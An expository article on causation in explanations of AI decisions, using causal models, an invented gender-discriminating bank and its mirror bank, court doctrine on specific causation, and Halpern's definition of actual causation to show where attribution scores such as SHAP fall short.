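# Actual and general causation in explanations of AI decisions

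## Explaining one decision of an AI system

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods to help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. The need for it arises because engineers who use machine learning do not write out a system's rules. They fit a model to past examples, and the finished model may hold millions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can follow by reading them. Such a model is usually called a black box. Researchers tried to explain black boxes before anyone spoke of XAI, but Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date its rise as an organised field to a 2016 funding programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the same year the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gave companies a legal reason to take an interest in XAI.

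Nobody has settled what counts as an explanation of an AI decision. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as the property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour. The audience matters because an account that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient. Afroogh and colleagues, who think the field has largely failed, define explainable AI (XAI) more narrowly, as the attempt to explain a black box after the fact with a second, simpler model or a measure of how important each variable was. The ISO/IEC specification also covers models simple enough for a person to read directly.

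A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs, for instance that a lender's model generally marks applicants down for missed payments. A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as why the lender refused a particular applicant. Neither can be inferred from the other. The general statement about missed payments can be true without helping a refused applicant who has never missed one, and an outsider who had a full account of that refusal would still know little about how the model treats everybody else.

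### Who wants an explanation

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who may want an explanation into four groups by purpose. Developers want to find and fix faults in a model. They know the technology well but often know little about the field where it is used, such as medicine or banking. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, check whether a system is fair, robust and lawful. Operators are professionals who use the outputs, like a doctor reading a risk estimate or a banker deciding on a loan, and they need explanations they can act on while working. Subjects are the patients and customers whom the decisions affect. They may never use the system themselves, and they want to understand a decision, contest it, or judge whether to trust it.

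Other lists are longer, such as ISO/IEC's, which has separate entries for data providers, system integrators and regulators, among others. The roles also overlap, as when a developer audits a model. Most operators and nearly all subjects have no training in machine learning. Such people are called lay users, whether they use a system or are affected by its decisions.

Dhar and colleagues match global explanations to developers and validators, and local ones to operators and subjects. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) makes a similar division by expertise, suggesting that non-experts may care about a single prediction and machine-learning experts more about a model's general behaviour. This is a rule of thumb, since a developer investigating one strange output also needs a local explanation, as does an auditor investigating a complaint.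 But it works well for the person affected, who usually has only one decision to deal with. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for XAI methods, says such a person may want to know the reason for the outcome and what would alter it, and the answers to these two questions may differ.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the GDPR, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have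 led to a different result. These explanations are meant to let the customer understand the decision and challenge it.

### Variables, causal models and interventions

Someone who asks why the operator refused the contract is asking about causes, and there is a standard way to write causes down. A causal model consists of variables, which can take different values, and equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill:

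```
gas level   = gas connected × gas knob
flame       = gas level × igniter
meat cooked = flame × meat on
```

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The variables "gas connected", "igniter" and "meat on" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. "Meat cooked" runs from 0 (raw) through 1 (rare) to 3 (well done). Four variables get their values from outside the model: gas connected, knob, igniter and meat on. The equations determine the others. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

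Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction. The variable on the left depends on those on the right, which matters when someone intervenes. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding the equation that normally determines it and leaving every other equation unchanged. To set the flame to 1, we replace the second equation with "flame = 1". The third equation then gives rare meat. The gas level stays at 3, because an intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes.

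A cook who sees a low flame while the igniter is pressed can infer that the gas is low, but a cook who has forced the flame low cannot. Randomised medical trials use this difference. A coin flip determines who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which would normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare". We can check a counterfactual in the model by keeping the outside values as they actually were, intervening to make the "had" part true, and solving the equations again. In this example the result is rare meat, so the counterfactual is true.

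### A bank that checks credit only for men

The same apparatus fits a loan decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, invent a lender they call the Old Boys' Club Bank. It grants a loan only to applicants who pass a credit check, it runs the check only on men, and it rejects everyone else outright. Three equations describe the procedure:

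```
check        = (gender = male)
check-failed = check AND (credit = bad)
loan         = (NOT check-failed) AND (gender = male)
```

Gender and credit are set outside the model, as the gas knob was. The bank performs a check exactly when the applicant is male. An applicant fails a check exactly when the bank performs one and the applicant's credit is bad. The bank grants the loan to a male applicant who has not failed a check.

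Two people apply. Bob is a man with bad credit, Alice a woman with bad credit, and the bank refuses both.

| Variable | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| gender | female | male |
| credit | bad | bad |
| check | no | yes |
| check-failed | no | yes |
| loan | refused | refused |

Bob is male, so the bank checks his credit. His credit is bad, so he fails the check and gets no loan. Alice's case differs from the first equation on, because the bank does not check her credit. The value of check-failed is therefore "no", which can be misread as meaning that she passed a check. Her form also shows bad credit, but she is refused because the last part of the third equation requires a male applicant.

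The middle rows of the table contain information that the inputs and the decision do not. Anyone who sent in applications and recorded the replies would learn only that men with good credit get loans and the other three kinds of applicant do not. On that record, gender and credit look interchangeable, since an applicant must be male and have good credit. A second bank could check everybody's credit first and then reject the women who pass. It would make the same decision as the first bank for all four kinds of applicant, but Alice would fail a credit check there.

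The example is deliberately simple. Trained models do not come with three readable equations, and a real lender's reliance on gender would probably be better hidden. Because every step is visible here, people who disagree about why the bank refused Alice cannot be disagreeing about what the bank did. They could still disagree about whether the cause was her gender, her credit, both together or neither, and the equations alone do not settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifying the actual causes of an outcome requires a further criterion, applied to the equations together with the values the variables actually had.

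### Causes of an output and causes in the world

"Why?" has a further ambiguity when a system predicts something, because the question can be about the output or about what is predicted. If a hospital's model marks a scan as showing a tumour, someone who asks why may want to know what in the image led the model to mark it, or what caused the tumour. The same ambiguity arises when a lender's model predicts a default. Something in the application produced the high risk score, and something else, perhaps the loss of a job, will cause the default if it happens.

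Afroogh and colleagues write that XAI by default "explains the model, not the world". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's output. Such a map doesn't help a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram decide whether to take a biopsy, because even a good map only highlights the lesion again. Afroogh and colleagues also object that talking about "reasons" and "decision factors" encourages people to mistake facts about a model for facts about a disease.

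The gap can also mislead people about what to do. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, describes a different lending system, where an applicant gets a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. People with savings above a million also tend to rent a safety deposit box at the bank, and in Beckers's model they always do. A machine-learning model fitted to past applications might pick up that everyone with a box got a loan, and predict approval from the box. That prediction would always be right, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent a box, because the box is an effect of wealth and has no influence on the lending decision. Savings of 45,001 would secure the loan whatever the income.

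If the bank let the fitted model make the decision, a box would start to help people get loans, but it would still not help them repay. So a feature can cause a system's output without causing the event that the output is about.

How much a variable helps a model predict an outcome can also differ from how much changing that variable would change the outcome. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in small artificial systems. In one system, a variable was an effect of the outcome, so it predicted the outcome well, but manipulating it would not have changed the outcome, just as a prescription for cancer drugs is good evidence of a tumour but does not cause it. In another system, a variable influenced the outcome only through an intermediate variable. The model had direct access to the intermediate variable and made little use of the earlier one, although manipulating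 the earlier one would have had a large effect on the outcome. The true causes are known because Flaxman and colleagues wrote the systems' equations themselves, but we cannot tell from such examples how often real data behave like this.

Alice and Bob want to know what caused an output, the bank's refusal. The bank reached it by its own procedure, so whether either of them would have repaid the loan is irrelevant. Beckers considers attribution scores, which assign each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction, suitable for such questions about a model's own behaviour. Urbaniak and colleagues designed their bank example to show that the scores can be wrong even for these questions.

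They differ partly over what Alice is asking. She may want to know which factors contributed to the outcome, and by how much. According to *CAS* (2026), SHAP and LIME, two widely used XAI methods, answer the question "what contributed to this prediction?" *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual answer as a list of numbers that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. Or Alice may want to know which facts caused the outcome, for example whether her bad credit, which the bank never looked at, had anything to do with the bank refusing her.

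## General causation and actual causation

General causation is a causal relation between kinds of event or between variables, as in "smoking causes cancer". Actual causation is a causal relation between particular facts in one case, as in "her smoking caused her cancer". Philosophers also call these type-level and token-level causation, or general and singular causation. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, bad credit causes refusals in general. Every man who applies with bad credit would get a loan if his credit were good. But this does not settle whether Alice's bad credit caused the bank to refuse her, which is a question about actual causation.

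Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, illustrates the features of actual causation with the example of Suzy, who throws a stone and breaks a window. "Suzy's throw caused the window to break" relates one throw, at one time and place, to one breakage. It does not imply anything about how well throws break windows in general, or about what usually breaks them. Its truth depends on what actually happened. Suzy's friend Billy might have broken the window, but he didn't. People usually make such claims after the fact, because it is hard to predict whether Suzy will throw the stone and hit the window, but easy to judge afterwards that her throw broke it. The claims also matter for blame, since we would hold Suzy responsible and expect her parents to pay. Hitchcock does not offer these features as a rigorous definition.

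Philosophers often define general causation by means of probability. In the version that Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, takes from earlier authors, a kind of event C causes a kind of event E if

```
P(E | C and B) > P(E | not-C and B)
```

where B is a background context, meaning some combination of the other factors that matter, such as diet, age and genes. In words, E is more probable with C than without it among people who are otherwise alike. Authors disagree about how many contexts this must hold in. Ellery Eells required it in all of them. Brian Skyrms and Elliott Sober required C to raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none, and John Dupré can be read as asking only for a weighted majority. A drug that cures most patients and harms the few with a rare gene would therefore count as a cause of recovery for Dupré but not for the others.

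Hitchcock adds that a causal claim has to compare the cause with an alternative. Smoking one pack a day causes lung cancer compared with smoking none. In a country where almost everyone smoked two packs, a health official could truthfully say that smoking only one helps prevent lung cancer.

### Why neither kind of claim settles the other

Hitchcock tests several ways of building the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" out of particular ones, and none works. The sentence can't mean that everyone's smoking gives them lung cancer, because many people don't smoke. Nor can it mean that every smoker gets lung cancer from smoking, because some never get the disease. "Smoking has caused lung cancer in at least one person" is too weak. Jim Fixx, who helped make jogging popular in the United States, died because of his last run, but we don't conclude that jogging causes death. A general claim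 can also be true without any instances, whereas a claim of actual causation can be true only if both the cause and the effect happened. For example, eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, although nobody has ever died that way.

General causation isn't enough to establish actual causation, although reasoning from the general to the particular looks more promising than the reverse. Smoking causes lung cancer, but David could smoke and develop lung cancer without his smoking having caused it. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) mentions a uranium miner who also smokes and gets lung cancer. Uranium mining and smoking both cause lung cancer, but a doctor can't tell from these facts whether the mining, the smoking or the two together caused the miner's tumour.

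Alice's bad credit is a simpler example. Bad credit is a general cause of refusal at her bank, but Urbaniak and colleagues judge that hers played no role because the bank never looked at it.

Statistics about similar people do not establish what caused one person's outcome. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the statistics can differ between them. Papineau (1985) supposes that 90% of people with a streptococcal infection recover after taking penicillin, but only 10% of those over 70 do. Someone over 70 who takes the drug and recovers belongs to both groups. The narrower group gives a better forecast, but a forecast of recovery does not show that the penicillin caused it.

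### Causes that make their effects less likely

A cause can also lower the probability of its effect. In an example from the philosopher Deborah Rosen, a golfer's ball hits a tree branch and bounces into the hole. In general, hitting a branch makes a ball less likely to go in, but on this occasion it caused the ball to go in.

The statistician I. J. Good published a version with numbers in the early 1960s, which Hitchcock retells. Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff, and his careful aim gives it a 90% chance of killing Sherlock Holmes below. Watson gets to the boulder first but cannot see Holmes, so he pushes it in a random direction, which cuts the chance of death to 10%. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. If the scene were repeated many times, Watson's push would kill Holmes far less often than Moriarty's. Watson's push therefore caused this death, even though pushes like his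 prevent deaths in general.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, described a case that gets the opposite verdict. A gardener sprays poison oak with a defoliant, which cuts the plant's chance of surviving the month from 90% to 10%. The plant survives, but nobody would say that the spraying caused it to survive. In both cases, an action lowers the chance of an outcome from 90% to 10% and the outcome still occurs, so something other than these probabilities must explain why only Watson's action seems to be a cause.

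Sober proposed in 1985 that general causation is a matter of probabilities and actual causation a matter of physical processes, such as the boulder's fall from Watson's hands to Holmes. Hitchcock objects that physical processes also connect the spraying with the living plant a month later. Eells's 1991 theory of actual causation still uses probability, but tracks how the probability of the effect changes over time. If the boulder can tip left, with a 98% chance of killing Holmes, or right, with a 2% chance, the probability of death falls to 10% when Watson pushes and then jumps to 98% as the boulder tips left. For Eells, that jump makes the push a cause of the death. The plant's chance of survival never jumped in this way, so the spraying did not cause its survival. But if the boulder had tipped right and still killed Holmes, Eells would have to deny that Watson's push caused the death. Hitchcock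 doubts that anyone's intuitions support treating the left and right cases differently.

Eells concluded that claims at one level support very few conclusions about the other. Hitchcock thinks one theory can cover both, provided that we state the alternative to which we are comparing the cause. Watson's push raised the chance of death from almost nothing to 10% compared with nobody pushing the boulder, but lowered it from 90% compared with Moriarty pushing it. People who say that Watson caused the death are making the first comparison, and people who say that Holmes died despite Watson's push are making the second. The gardening story offers no natural alternative in which the plant was almost certain to die. If the gardener had considered a more expensive spray that kills 99% of plants, it would be natural to say that using the 90% spray caused the plant to survive.

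This reply deals well with causes that lower the probability of their effects, but it helps less with events that raise the probability of an effect without causing it. The miner's smoking raised the chance of lung cancer compared with not smoking, and the cancer occurred, whether or not the smoking contributed to it. Hitchcock draws a similar distinction in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*. He thinks philosophers already know how to handle causes that seem not to raise the probability of their effects, and that they have largely ignored events that raise a probability without causing anything.

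By 2001 Hitchcock had come to think that "singular versus general" combined two distinctions, one of which is between actual causation and causal tendencies. Jakob (2006), in *Hitchcock's (2001) treatment of singular and general causation*, considers these extra concepts unnecessary, but they are useful for describing Watson's push. "Watson's push made Holmes's death less likely" is a singular claim, because it is about one push on one day. Yet it describes what the push tended to do, and it would be just as true if Holmes had walked away.

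### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statisticians make a related distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that statistics should concentrate on measuring the effects of causes, which experiments can do, rather than searching for the causes of a given effect. Philip Dawid illustrated the difference in 2000 with the example of a headache. Someone with a headache who asks whether an aspirin would help is asking about the effects of a cause. Someone who took an aspirin earlier and now feels better may ask whether the aspirin was the reason, which is a question about the cause of an effect. A good trial of aspirin helps a great deal in answering the first question, but much less in answering the second. This distinction is not exactly the same as the one between general and actual causation, since both people are asking about a single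 headache.

A perfect trial shows how large the gap between general and actual causation can be. Suppose researchers flip a coin to decide who is exposed to a substance, the number of participants is enormous, everyone complies and nobody drops out. If 12% of the exposed people and 10% of the unexposed people fall ill, the trial establishes that exposure raises the average risk by two percentage points. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an exposed person who fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. This is the probability that the person's exposure passes the but-for test, which counts a fact as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

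Everyone in the trial would respond to exposure in one of four ways: ill either way, ill only if exposed, ill only if unexposed, or well either way. The researchers can't see who belongs where, because each person is either exposed or not, and what would have happened otherwise stays hidden. They know only that, for every 1,000 people, 120 would fall ill if all were exposed and 100 if none were. Very different populations fit those two totals:

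| People per 1,000 | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill either way | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Ill only if exposed | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Ill only if unexposed | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Well either way | 880 | 840 | 780 |
| Total ill if all are exposed | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total ill if none are exposed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of necessity | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The probability of necessity is the number of people who fall ill only if exposed, divided by the 120 who fall ill when exposed. To find its limits, let *a* be the share of people who fall ill either way, *h* the share whom exposure harms (ill only if exposed) and *p* the share whom it protects (ill only if unexposed). Then

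```
a + h = 0.12
a + p = 0.10
so h = 0.02 + p
```

Since *p* cannot be negative, *h* is at least 0.02, so the probability of necessity is at least (0.12 − 0.10)/0.12 = 1/6. But *h* can be as high as 0.12, if there is nobody who would fall ill in both cases, and the probability is then 1. The perfect trial shows only that the probability is between 1/6 and 1, and more participants would not narrow the range.

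A population could reach the upper limit. Suppose half the population carries a certain gene, and exposure raises carriers' risk from 0 to 24% but lowers everyone else's from 20% to 0. The average risks are 12% with exposure and 10% without, exactly as in the trial, but every exposed person who fell ill is a carrier who would otherwise have stayed well. Yet by Eells's standard, exposure would not be a general cause of the illness in this population, because it lowers the risk for non-carriers.

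The trial does not show whether exposure ever prevents the illness, so to get a single number we need to assume that it never does. Under this assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, *p* is 0, *h* is 0.02, and the probability of necessity is exactly 1/6, as in population A. Urbaniak and colleagues note that researchers can compute such probabilities from data alone if they make a similar assumption and exposure is unrelated to people's other risks. Researchers can sometimes refute monotonicity by finding a group that exposure protects, like the people without the gene. Failing to find one is only weak evidence for monotonicity, because the protected people may be scattered across the groups examined. The assumption is easier to accept for a poison than for a medicine that has both benefits and side effects.

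The trial does not measure how a person's two possible outcomes are related. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, develop a mathematical theory in which an actual and an imagined world can share any amount of information, from none to the maximum. If they shared none in the trial, knowing a person's outcome with exposure would not help predict their outcome without it. The probability of necessity would then be 0.90, the chance that an unexposed person stays well. If the two outcomes overlapped as much as possible, it would be 1/6.

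Even an exact probability of necessity would not always establish what actually caused an outcome. Sometimes one cause produces an outcome and so stops a backup cause from operating (preemption). Without the first cause, the backup would have produced the same outcome.

### General and specific causation in court

Courts meet this problem in toxic-injury cases, where someone claims that a chemical or drug made them ill. Lawyers call the question about the individual "specific causation". The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) is a handbook for US federal judges, now in its fourth edition. In its toxicology chapter, Eaton and colleagues treat general causation as the question of whether a chemical can cause a certain effect, and specific causation as the question of whether it did so in a particular person. To answer the second question, an expert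 has to consider how much of the chemical the person was exposed to, when and how often, and what else could have caused the disease.

According to Eaton and colleagues, toxicological studies alone rarely give direct evidence about one person. Carbon monoxide and lead poisoning are exceptions because a blood test can show a level high enough to explain the symptoms. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, has a similar limit. *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (2012) points out that epidemiologists developed their methods to prove general causation, while courts often care more about the plaintiff's own disease.

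Some courts infer actual causation from general causation by requiring that exposure at least double the risk of disease. They use this rule because a plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the disease. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people, then the lower limit used in the trial example is 1 − 1/RR, which exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2. If 24% of exposed people and 10% of unexposed people fell ill, then at least 140 of every 240 exposed people who fell ill, or 58%, would have stayed well without the exposure. In the original trial, RR is 1.2 and the lower limit is 17%, so the plaintiff would lose under this rule.

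Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the doubling-of-risk test. Eaton and colleagues cite the Havner rule in Texas, which demands reliable studies with a statistically significant relative risk above 2. They contrast it with *Hardeman v. Monsanto*, a 2021 case about the weedkiller glyphosate, in which a federal appeals court said it had never required such a hard line. They also describe the Texas rule as a requirement for general causation, which is strange because the test is about whether exposure was necessary for one patient's illness. An exposure that raises the risk from 10% to 12% in a perfect trial can cause the illness, even though the increase is far from a doubling.

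The main objection to the rule is that a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause, because 1 − 1/RR is the lowest value that the probability of necessity can take. If a sound study of people like the plaintiff finds a relative risk above 2, the plaintiff has a good argument. If the study finds 1.2, the probability could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, and a court that dismisses the case assumes that the exposure never protects anyone.

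Timing creates a further problem, even if the exposure never protects anyone. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a particular case of disease as something that was necessary for the disease "at the moment it occurred", other conditions being fixed. In population A, 100 people in every 1,000 would fall ill during the trial with or without exposure. If exposure makes 40 of them ill years earlier, researchers who count cases at the end still find 120 with exposure and 100 without. But exposure was necessary for the illness at the time it struck in 60 of the 120 cases, these 40 and the 20 who would otherwise have stayed well. The probability that exposure caused a given case in the exposed group is therefore one half, three times the one sixth calculated from the relative risk.

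The epidemiology chapter of the Manual's previous edition used earlier onset as an argument against the doubling rule. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a lawyer's blog, replies in defense of the rule that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for separate periods after first exposure. These calculations would reveal an excess of early cases among the exposed, but they wouldn't identify the patients whose illness came early, and many studies report only one overall relative risk.

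Eaton and colleagues' own objection is about dose. Suppose that studies find an 80% increase in risk among workers exposed to ten parts per million of a chemical for twenty years. A plaintiff exposed to fifty parts per million for the same period would fail a strict version of the rule, because no study shows a doubling of risk. But the 80% figure is for workers with a fifth of the plaintiff's exposure, and a toxicologist would have little doubt that five times the dose more than doubles the risk.

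General evidence can sometimes nearly establish the cause of a single case. Angiosarcoma of the liver is a very rare cancer, and one of the first studies of workers exposed to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, found a relative risk of 97. If the exposure accounts for the whole increase in risk, at least 96 of every 97 such cancers among the exposed workers would not have occurred without it. The inference is this strong because hardly anyone gets the disease for another reason. Lenders refuse people for many reasons, so a statistic about refusals in general will seldom be as informative about one applicant.

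### Where attribution scores fit

An attribution score is a third kind of statement. Unlike a general causal claim, it concerns a single case, so it is easy to mistake for a claim of actual causation.

A hypothetical lender adds up points and refuses anyone below 50. The average applicant has 60. One applicant gets 20 points fewer than average for a low income and 5 fewer for a short time in the current job. The total is 35, so the lender refuses the loan. An attribution method could correctly report −20 for income and −5 for the job. An average time in the job would have raised the total to 40, still too low for a loan, while an average income would have raised it to 55, enough for approval even with the short time in the job. The −5 accurately measures how much the short time in the job lowered the total, but it would be a mistake to tell the applicant that the short time in the job caused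 the refusal. The −5 describes a tendency in one case, as does the statement that Watson's push made Holmes's death less likely.

The score also depends on other applicants. If the lender's average applicant had an equally short time in the job, the −5 would become 0, even if nothing about this applicant or the lender's procedure changed. Whether the short time in the job caused this refusal depends on the applicant's own values and the lender's rules.

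Scores that divide up a total also differ from causes because several causes can each be necessary for the same outcome. Eaton and colleagues report that hepatitis B infection raises the risk of liver cancer about tenfold, the food contaminant aflatoxin B1 about threefold, and the two together about sixtyfold. If these figures reflect causation, removing the aflatoxin from people with both would cut their relative risk from 60 to 10, so it was necessary in at least 83% of their cancers. Removing the infection would cut the relative risk from 60 to 3, so it was necessary in at least 95%. These percentages add up to far more than 100 because most of these cancers needed both causes, so a method that must divide 100% between the two causes cannot produce them.

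The two kinds of statement differ in Alice's case. Urbaniak and colleagues report that the attribution method SHAP tends to split responsibility for her refusal about evenly between gender and credit, but they hold that her gender was the actual cause and her credit was not. The but-for test does not support their view, because a man with Alice's credit would also have been refused, and so would a woman with good credit. If her gender was still the cause, actual causation must require something other than passing that test.

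## When a fact counts as an actual cause

To apply the but-for test in a causal model, we change one fact by intervention, let the equations determine everything else, and see whether the outcome changes. Bob's bad credit passes the test because with good credit he would have passed the check at the Old Boys' Club Bank and got the loan. His gender does not, because the bank would also have refused a woman.

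Changing only Alice's gender or only her credit would still have left her without a loan. So by the but-for test neither one caused the refusal, although the bank's procedure uses no other information about her.

### Preemption and overdetermination

The test fails in the same way in a well-known example that *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) takes from the philosophical literature. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, but we still want to say that she broke the bottle and that Billy did not. This is called preemption, because Suzy's throw produced the outcome and so stopped Billy's from having any effect.

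Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, mention a legal example with two fires approaching a house. If fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, many juries would consider fire A the actual cause of the damage, even if fire B would certainly have destroyed it otherwise. Urbaniak and colleagues see preemption in Alice's case too, because her gender stopped the bank from checking her credit, so her credit could not affect the decision.

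Suppose that both stones hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. This is overdetermination, in which several causes operate and each would have sufficed alone. Again, neither throw passes the but-for test, but here there is no reason to single out Suzy.

The simplest causal model is the same for both stories:

```
bottle shatters = Suzy throws OR Billy throws
```

Since Suzy and Billy play identical roles in this equation, nothing in it could make her a cause and him not. Halpern and Pearl therefore describe the preemption story with two more variables, for whose stone hits the bottle while it is still whole:

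```
Suzy hits       = Suzy throws
Billy hits      = Billy throws AND NOT Suzy hits
bottle shatters = Suzy hits OR Billy hits
```

Both children throw, Suzy hits, and Billy does not.

### Halpern's definition

Halpern and Pearl first published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, a set of facts (often just one fact) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

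1. The facts hold and the outcome occurred.
2. If the facts had been different in some way, and certain other variables had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have occurred.
3. No smaller set of these facts meets conditions 1 and 2.

The variables that keep their actual values are called witnesses. We hold them in place by intervention, so they keep those values even where their own equations would now give something else. Let X be the candidate facts with actual values x, Y the outcome with actual value y, and W the witnesses with actual values w. Condition 2 then becomes

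```
for some choice of W and some values x':
setting X to x' and holding W at w gives Y ≠ y
```

We can also choose no witnesses, in which case condition 2 is the but-for test. So any single fact that passes the but-for test is a cause, and allowing witnesses only adds causes. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant facts out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

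To test Suzy's throw, we hold "Billy hits" at "no" and suppose that she does not throw. Neither stone hits the bottle, so it stays whole, and her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's stone still hits the bottle if he doesn't throw. No choice of witness changes this, since witnesses keep their actual values and Suzy actually threw and hit.

The earlier versions also allowed witnesses to take values that they did not actually have, which made some facts count as causes when they should not. In one example, A loads a gun for B, but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner by loading and firing another gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl added a condition in 2005 to deal with this example. The 2015 version needs no extra condition, because B did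 not fire and the test of whether A's loading was a cause may not assume that B did.

### Why the bank refused Alice

In Alice's case "check-failed" is "no", because the bank never checked her credit. Under the bank's third equation, any man who has not failed a check gets a loan. So if we keep "check-failed" at "no" and change her gender to male, Alice gets the loan. Her gender was therefore an actual cause of the refusal.

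Alice's credit was not a cause of the denial. Under the same equation, no woman gets a loan, so improving Alice's credit without changing her gender would not get her one, whatever witnesses we choose. Gender and credit together are not a cause either, because gender meets the conditions alone and condition 3 excludes the larger set.

In this test, we imagine Alice as a man with bad credit who does not fail the bank's check, even though the bank's own rules make that impossible. We can allow this because the comparison is meant to show what the refusal actually depended on, and failing a credit check was no part of what happened to Alice. If the imagined Alice failed one, that would add a second reason for refusal and hide the effect of the first.

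Bob's being male caused the bank to check his credit. The check caused the refusal, since under the bank's equations a man whose credit isn't checked gets the loan. But his being male did not cause the refusal, because no woman gets a loan. So a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the final outcome. Beckers (2021) writes in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that philosophers now broadly accept this.

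### The mirror bank

We can now write equations for the second bank, the one that checks everybody's credit first and looks at gender only if the credit is good:

```
gender-check  = (credit = good)
gender-failed = gender-check AND (gender = female)
loan          = (NOT gender-failed) AND (credit = good)
```

These are the equations of the Old Boys' Club Bank with gender and credit swapped, so we call this the mirror bank. It makes the same four decisions, but it refuses Alice after checking her credit but not her gender.

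The next table shows the results of testing Alice's gender and credit at each bank, first with no witness and then holding fixed the result of the check the bank skipped ("check-failed = no" at the first bank and "gender-failed = no" at the mirror bank).

| Change | Witness | Old Boys' Club Bank | Mirror bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender to male | none | refused | refused |
| credit to good | none | refused | refused |
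| gender to male | result of skipped check | **loan** | refused |
| credit to good | result of skipped check | refused | **loan** |

At the mirror bank, Alice's credit caused the refusal and her gender did not. For every other kind of applicant the two banks agree on the causes as well as the decision:

| Applicant | Decision at both banks | Cause at Old Boys' Club Bank | Cause at mirror bank |
|---|---|---|---|
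| Man, good credit | loan | gender; credit | gender; credit |
| Man, bad credit (Bob) | refused | credit | credit |
| Woman, good credit | refused | gender | gender |
| Woman, bad credit (Alice) | refused | gender | credit |

The two banks' decisions never differ, so any method that works only from inputs and outputs must give the same reason for both banks refusing Alice. If the causes differ, that reason is wrong for at least one bank. More data would not help, because the method would have to use information about what happens between the input and the output.

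The problem arises only in the last row. In the other three rows, every cause passes the but-for test, which requires only inputs and outputs. Methods that treat a system as a black box can therefore find many actual causes, but they cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination or identify which cause preempted the other.

Both banks discriminate against women in general, and both would have refused Alice for her gender if her credit had been good. But the Old Boys' Club Bank rejected her for being a woman, while the mirror bank rejected her under a rule that it also applies to men. This difference matters if she wants to complain, though it doesn't help her get a loan, since neither bank would lend to her unless both her gender and her credit were different.

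### How the choice of variables affects the verdict

We could also describe either bank with a single equation:

```
loan = (gender = male) AND (credit = good)
```

This gives the right decision for every applicant, but it contains no intermediate step to hold fixed. If we change only Alice's gender or only her bad credit, the other still leads to a refusal. Changing both gets her the loan, so by Halpern's definition the cause is now the pair {gender, credit}, and each fact is only part of a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues get the same pair when they apply the but-for test to sets of facts without witnesses. They find this unsatisfactory because we must then say either that no single feature was responsible or that both were equally responsible, regardless of what the bank did.

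An actual cause is always a cause relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". In a model of a forest fire, oxygen is a cause of the fire if the modeller includes a variable for it, but not if they treat it as background. In Halpern and Pearl's view, this rightly shifts the argument to the choice of model, because people who disagree about a cause, in court for example, are often disagreeing about which description of the events is better.

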